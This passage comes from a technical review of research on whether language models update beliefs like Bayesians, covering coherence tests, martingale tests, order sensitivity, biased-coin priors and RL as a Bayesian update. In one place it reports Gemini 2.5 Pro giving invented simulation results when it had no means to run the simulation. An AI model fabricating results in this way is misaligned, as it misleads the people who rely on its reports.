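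*Latent Coherence*, also from October 2026, tests a rule that takes more judgement to follow. For example, the probability of rain must equal the average of its probabilities with and without a storm front, weighted by how likely each case is. If a model gives rain an 80% chance with a front and a 20% chance without one, and gives the front a 50% chance, its overall probability of rain must be 50%. The paper found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with better coherence, and persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong.

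Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that earlier models also deviated from probability theory, in much the same ways as people do. They suggest an explanation based on the Bayesian Sampler, a model from psychology in which a person estimates a probability from a few imagined cases and then adjusts it towards 50%. Suppose two exclusive events each have a probability of 10%, and the adjustment moves every estimate a fifth of the way to 50%. Each event then gets 18%, but the estimate for either happening is 26%, when coherence requires it to be their sum, 36%. Each estimate may be a sensible response to a small sample, even though no prior is consistent with all three.

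### Updating with and without reasoning

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in ProteinWorld, an artificial laboratory with eight made-up classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt states the prior and all the probabilities needed to interpret the results. They also used 20 Questions, where nobody can specify the correct probabilities in advance, so they built the reference posterior from the model's own judgements about single answers. If a model starts from even odds between an otter and a cat, and gives the otter a 90% chance of a "yes" to one question and 80% to another, and the cat 30% and 50%, then two yeses should make the otter 4.8 times as likely as the cat (0.72 to 0.15).

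Without written reasoning, all five open models departed far from the reference in both settings. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior in the simple version of ProteinWorld, and their remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that the problem needed a simulation, but without a way to run one, it reported invented results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and closely matched the reference.

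The failures without reasoning therefore look like a limit on how much a model can compute before it has to answer. More training might raise that limit, but extra reasoning steps or a calculator remove it. The invented results are a different problem, because a model could report that it had run no simulation regardless of how much it can compute. ProteinWorld shows only that a model can apply Bayes' rule to numbers it is given. In *Latent Coherence*, models had to infer the relevant quantities from context, and longer reasoning didn't help.

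### Martingale tests

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the best-known argument that language models are not Bayesian. It uses the martingale property, under which a predictor's expected next forecast equals its current one.

Suppose a model has seen 50 flips, 35 of them heads, and gives the next flip a 69% chance of heads. It then generates 100 more flips from its own forecasts, and this is repeated many times. If the model treats the flips as exchangeable, the hundredth generated flip should also be heads in 69% of the runs. Falck and colleagues checked this, and also whether each generated flip was as closely related to distant later flips as to the next one. They compared the results with the range produced by a Bayesian with a uniform prior.

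They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, on three kinds of data:

- **Coin flips.** With 50 observed flips and 25 generated ones, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 generated flips, failures were more common.
- **Numbers from a normal distribution.** After 100 observed numbers, every model in the reported comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.
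- **Patient records in words.** Each record gave a symptom and a diagnosis. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty fell with more flips. Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's uncertainty fell more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

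They explain why the difference matters with the example of a clinical trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company uses a model to simulate the other 50, the simulation adds no evidence, so on average it shouldn't change the model's forecast for any patient. A model that fails the martingale test can forecast better results for a drug just because its own simulated results were added to its input.

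Long simulations are a hard test. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it goes astray in 22% of runs with 25 steps and 63% of runs with 100. Falck and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, so they kept most runs short and discarded outliers. The conclusion also depends on which states are considered, because a Bayesian who allows for sources that change or follow a pattern can fail the test too. The test detects a departure but doesn't measure how much it raises the loss. Samples alone also make it hard to tell a drifting forecast from sampling noise, so *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the model's forecast probabilities directly.

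### Do the violations average out?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian for exchangeable data. But they argue that the departures raise the loss only slightly and come from position encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position.

Their main theorem compares a model's forecast for one ordering of the examples with the average of its forecasts over all orderings:

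average Bayes gap for one ordering = Bayes gap of the averaged forecast + order-averaging gain

The gap here is measured against a chosen Bayesian reference. Averaging a model's forecasts over equally likely orders of the same data never increases its average log loss, because log loss is convex. Suppose a model sees the same coin flips in two orders, and forecasts heads with probability 60% after one and 80% after the other. Replacing both forecasts with 70% lowers the average log loss by 0.025 if the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The reduction is at least 0.010 whatever the coin's bias, because the two orders are equally likely for any fixed coin.

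The theorem offered in the models' defence also proves that they are dominated. If the states are fixed coins, a forecast averaged over orderings beats an order-sensitive one in every state where the two can differ. Chlon and colleagues measured the size of this gain. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, averaging over 16 orderings of the worked examples lowered the log loss of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.7235 to 0.7212. When the models had to answer from a set of retrieved passages, the gain was much larger for Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.104 per token, but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

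Chlon and colleagues also measured the gap between the Qwen models' forecasts and a Bayesian's. After 256 coin flips, with 1% of a uniform forecast mixed in, the gap was at most 0.020 bits for the 7B model and 0.011 bits for the 14B model. As they acknowledge, this is limited evidence, because after 256 flips almost any sensible method gives nearly the same forecast. They add a comparison with a predictor that repeats the observed frequencies. After a single item from a source with four symbols, that predictor gives the other three zero probability, and the model's order-averaged forecast is over 3 bits closer than the predictor's to the Bayesian's. The fit is looser in a linear regression with two inputs, where the 7B model's gap was still 0.32 bits after 100 examples.

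A small gap also allows substantial order sensitivity. By another of their results, a gap of 0.020 bits allows a root-mean-square difference of up to about 17 percentage points between forecasts for two random orderings.

To test the role of position encoding, Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example. This cut the variance across orderings by a factor of 21 but raised the log loss from 0.616 to 0.636. They also trained small transformers on coin flips. A version with no position encoding and a final step that ignores order had essentially no order sensitivity. Versions with ordinary position encodings had variances between 0.00000001 and 0.000001. The pretrained Qwen model's variance, measured in a separate test, was 0.005.

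Chlon and colleagues conclude that order sensitivity is a property of the position encoding. The encoding makes order sensitivity possible, but the small networks learned to have almost none, apparently because order never mattered in their training data. In ordinary text, order matters a great deal. Training on exchangeable data could therefore probably remove most of the violation, though the two tests differ in more than the training data.

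Averaging over orderings doesn't fully support the claim either, because the averaged forecasts, like the earlier average of two coin predictors, can still give heads-tails and tails-heads different probabilities, and so fit no prior over coins. A model's log loss can still be close to a Bayesian's, which is useful for someone who needs accurate forecasts, but that doesn't show that the model has the single prior that step 4 of the argument about AI requires.

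There is some evidence that the models use a stored count, as a Bayesian could. Chlon and colleagues took the part of Qwen's activations that tracks the flips so far and copied it from one prompt into a second. This moved the second prompt's forecast 85–88% of the way to the first's, while copying a random part of the same size had no such effect.

### Biased coins

A model could also update correctly from a bad prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) studied open models from 2023 and 2024, most with between 2 and 8 billion weights. They used 50 phrasings of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favoured heads. Models that hadn't been tuned to follow instructions generally gave heads a probability of 60–80% whatever bias the prompt stated, while tuned models responded more to the stated bias. Showing models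 the results of flips worked better. Three flips made a clear difference, but even 100 didn't make the forecasts fully match the coin's bias.

Gupta and colleagues then switched the coin from 75% heads to 25% after 50 flips, and fitted an updating rule to the forecasts. The rule keeps counts of heads and tails, and multiplies both by a number γ before adding each new flip. If γ is 1, this is exact Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. If γ is smaller, older flips count for less, and in the long run the latest flip has a weight of 1 − γ. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation the rule implies for its forecasts on a coin with a constant 20% chance of heads.

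| Model | γ | Weight of the latest flip | Spread of forecasts on a steady coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 10 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% | 24 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 23 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% | 29 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 17 points |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% | 9 points |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and attribute most of the error to the models' priors. But the discount is more than slight for several of these models. A forecaster that gives half the weight to the latest flip never learns a coin's bias, however many flips it sees. Gupta and colleagues also report that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, though it raised Mistral's.

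Whether discounting is a mistake depends on whether the source can change. For fixed coins, discounting is dominated, by the argument about averaging over orders. But their coin changed. Ten flips after the switch, a Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin would still give heads a probability of about 66%, while the rule with γ = 0.88 gives 39%, much closer to the new rate of 25%. A Bayesian whose prior allows for sudden changes would also discount old flips, and text changes subject often enough to make such a prior reasonable.

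In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) fed coin flips one at a time to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion weights. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often overshot towards 0% or 100%. Overshooting doesn't rule out a prior over coins with fixed biases. Someone certain that every coin lands heads either 5% or 95% of the time would forecast a 95% chance of heads after seeing 75 heads in 100 flips. That person is a Bayesian with a bad prior, and no other policy dominates theirs.

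In a second test, a model was given a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more reliably, but their predictions didn't reliably improve. The comparison slightly favors the Bayesian reference, which used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the prompt gave only averages. But asking the model to condition on its own best guess of the type could improve the prediction, so it hadn't been fully using what it had inferred.

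### The shape of the learning curve

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, looked at how quickly a model improves with more examples. Suppose each possible task m has a prior probability ρₘ and gives each example a probability Pₘ. A Bayesian's probability for the next example, after n similar ones, is

(sum over tasks of ρₘ × Pₘⁿ⁺¹) / (sum over tasks of ρₘ × Pₘⁿ)

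Suppose there are only two possible tasks. The right one has a prior of 1% and gives each example a probability of 0.9, while the other gives each example 0.5. The table shows the probability a Bayesian assigns to the next example with this prior and with one 100 times smaller.

| Examples seen | Prior of 1% | Prior of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

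Cutting the right task's prior probability by a factor of 100 delays learning by only about eight examples, because each example multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.8.

Arora and colleagues fitted this law to small GPT-2 models trained on the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic law. When they fitted the whole curve, the logistic law was slightly better. On seven Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion weights, every law's average error was between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

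They therefore call the Bayesian account compatible with the data but don't claim to have proved it. Their practical version of the law is also more flexible than Bayes' rule, because it multiplies the number of examples by a fitted constant. A model that gave every example half the weight that Bayes' rule does could still fit the curve perfectly.

The fitted priors indicate how later training changes a model. On the artificial data, light fine-tuning on one source mainly raised that source's prior and left the model's knowledge of the others largely intact. Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse outputs changed more of the model's knowledge, and damaged even what it knew about the favoured source. Arora and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that instruction tuning made unwanted behaviour less likely at the outset but did not remove the model's ability to learn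 it from context.

### Teaching a model to update

If models update poorly because of how they were trained, suitable training should fix the problem. Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models on a flight-booking task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user prefers. The assistant has to infer the fixed weights the user gives to departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes in the early rounds.

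Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the resulting versions of Gemma 2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026). The original model agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is chance. The copy trained on true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the copy trained on the assistant agreed 84% of the time. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy, so the architecture doesn't prevent a pretrained model from learning to ignore order.

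The result seems to conflict with the earlier proof that training on true outcomes leads to the posterior predictive. This may be partly because the two copies had different targets. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user values flights A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and a 40% chance that the values are 0, 0.9 and 1. A is the user's most likely choice. B is never the user's first choice, but it has the highest expected value, at 0.9 against 0.6 for A. A network trained on true choices should therefore learn to pick A, while the Bayesian assistant recommends B.

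Different targets probably don't explain everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded each copy's estimate of the user's weights from its activations, and the estimates were closer to the Bayesian posterior in the copy trained on the assistant's recommendations. When they fed each copy's decoded beliefs into the exact decision rule, that copy was about as accurate as its beliefs allowed, while the other had information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. Moving beliefs from the first copy into the second improved the second's recommendations, though not to the first's level. The assistant's recommendations may be easier to learn from because each reflects an average over all the outcomes of an uncertain situation, whereas a true choice reveals only one.

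### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

Developers usually train a base model on text and then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely. A common method maximizes

expected reward − β × KL divergence of the new policy from the base model

The second term penalizes large changes, and β sets the size of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives the standard solution. For an answer y with reward r(y),

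new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the whole objective as β ln Z minus β times the divergence of the policy from this solution. Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is smallest, at zero, when the two are equal.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. It is exactly Bayes' rule if β is 1 and the reward is the log-probability of some evidence given y. But most rewards, such as a user's rating or a point for a correct answer, aren't log-probabilities. Fan therefore calls the result a generalized Bayesian update.

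The difference matters for *calibration*, meaning that answers given with 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Suppose a base model is calibrated on a group of questions it can't tell apart, where answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 1, the optimal new policy gives A with probability 78%. With β = 0.1, it gives A with probability 99%. The model has learned nothing new about the questions. It answers correctly more often, but its answer probabilities no longer measure how likely the answers are to be right.

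Always answering A isn't dominated behaviour for a policy whose job is to choose answers, because it is right more often than answering A 70% of the time. It is a problem only for someone who reads the model's probabilities as forecasts. A developer who wants calibrated forecasts can have the model state a probability and use a reward that is highest on average for the correct one, such as minus the squared error. Loss of calibration may be one reason GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the coin-flip martingale tests, and Falck and colleagues also suggest instruction tuning as a possible cause.

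Fan's result describes the ideal solution, which practical algorithms only approximate. The formula also assigns zero probability to any answer that the base model rules out, and an answer with a base probability of one in a million will almost never appear in training and be rewarded. Fan says this is why developers usually fine-tune on good examples before starting reinforcement learning.

### Choosing what to find out

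Unlike a forecaster, which only has to update on what it sees, an agent also has to decide what to look at. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, the models chose their own experiments and questions. A good choice is the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most. With eight equally likely classes, a yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a question about a single class gives 0.54 bits on average.

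Filbry and colleagues compared each model with a Bayesian that chose its own experiments. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below the Bayesian's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, so its choice of experiments must have been about as good. However, these experiments carry no losses of their own, unlike trying an unfamiliar machine in a bandit problem.

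Inefficient exploration can be non-dominated. Someone who asks about the eight classes one at a time needs 4.4 questions on average, compared with three for someone who always splits the remaining classes in half. But the person asking one at a time needs only one question if the first class is the right one. Asking one at a time is also the Bayes policy for a prior that gives each class twice the probability of the next. Training that removed only dominated policies could therefore leave this policy in place, while training on average performance would remove it as long as the classes were about equally common.

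### Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

The formula for reinforcement learning also shows how easily a single set of choices fits a utility function. If a base model gives every answer some probability, then any new policy that does the same is optimal for the reward

r(y) = β × ln(new probability of y / base probability of y)

This is another version of Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes something. To test coherence, we have to compare choices across prompts. Suppose the base model is indifferent between options A, B and C, and the trained model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. With β = 1, each of these rates implies a reward difference of ln 9. The reward difference between A and C must then be twice as large, so the model should choose A over C 98.8% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, we can't assign each option a single reward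 that fits all three rates.

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list, so Samanta and colleagues rotate the options and average the results. This is sensible for measuring forecasts, but it can hide a failure when measuring choices. A model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all of them, which fits a constant utility function. Indifference and a preferential gap would also look the same without Thornley's test of slightly improving one option.

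A model's choices can also depart from its stated beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) separates two questions, whether a model acts on the probabilities it states and whether those probabilities obey the rules of probability. A model can act on its stated probabilities even when they break those rules. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of a dry day at 50% could act on both numbers and buy both Dutch book tickets at 45 or 50 cents each. It loses nothing at those prices, so whether anyone sees the incoherence depends on which bets the model is offered.
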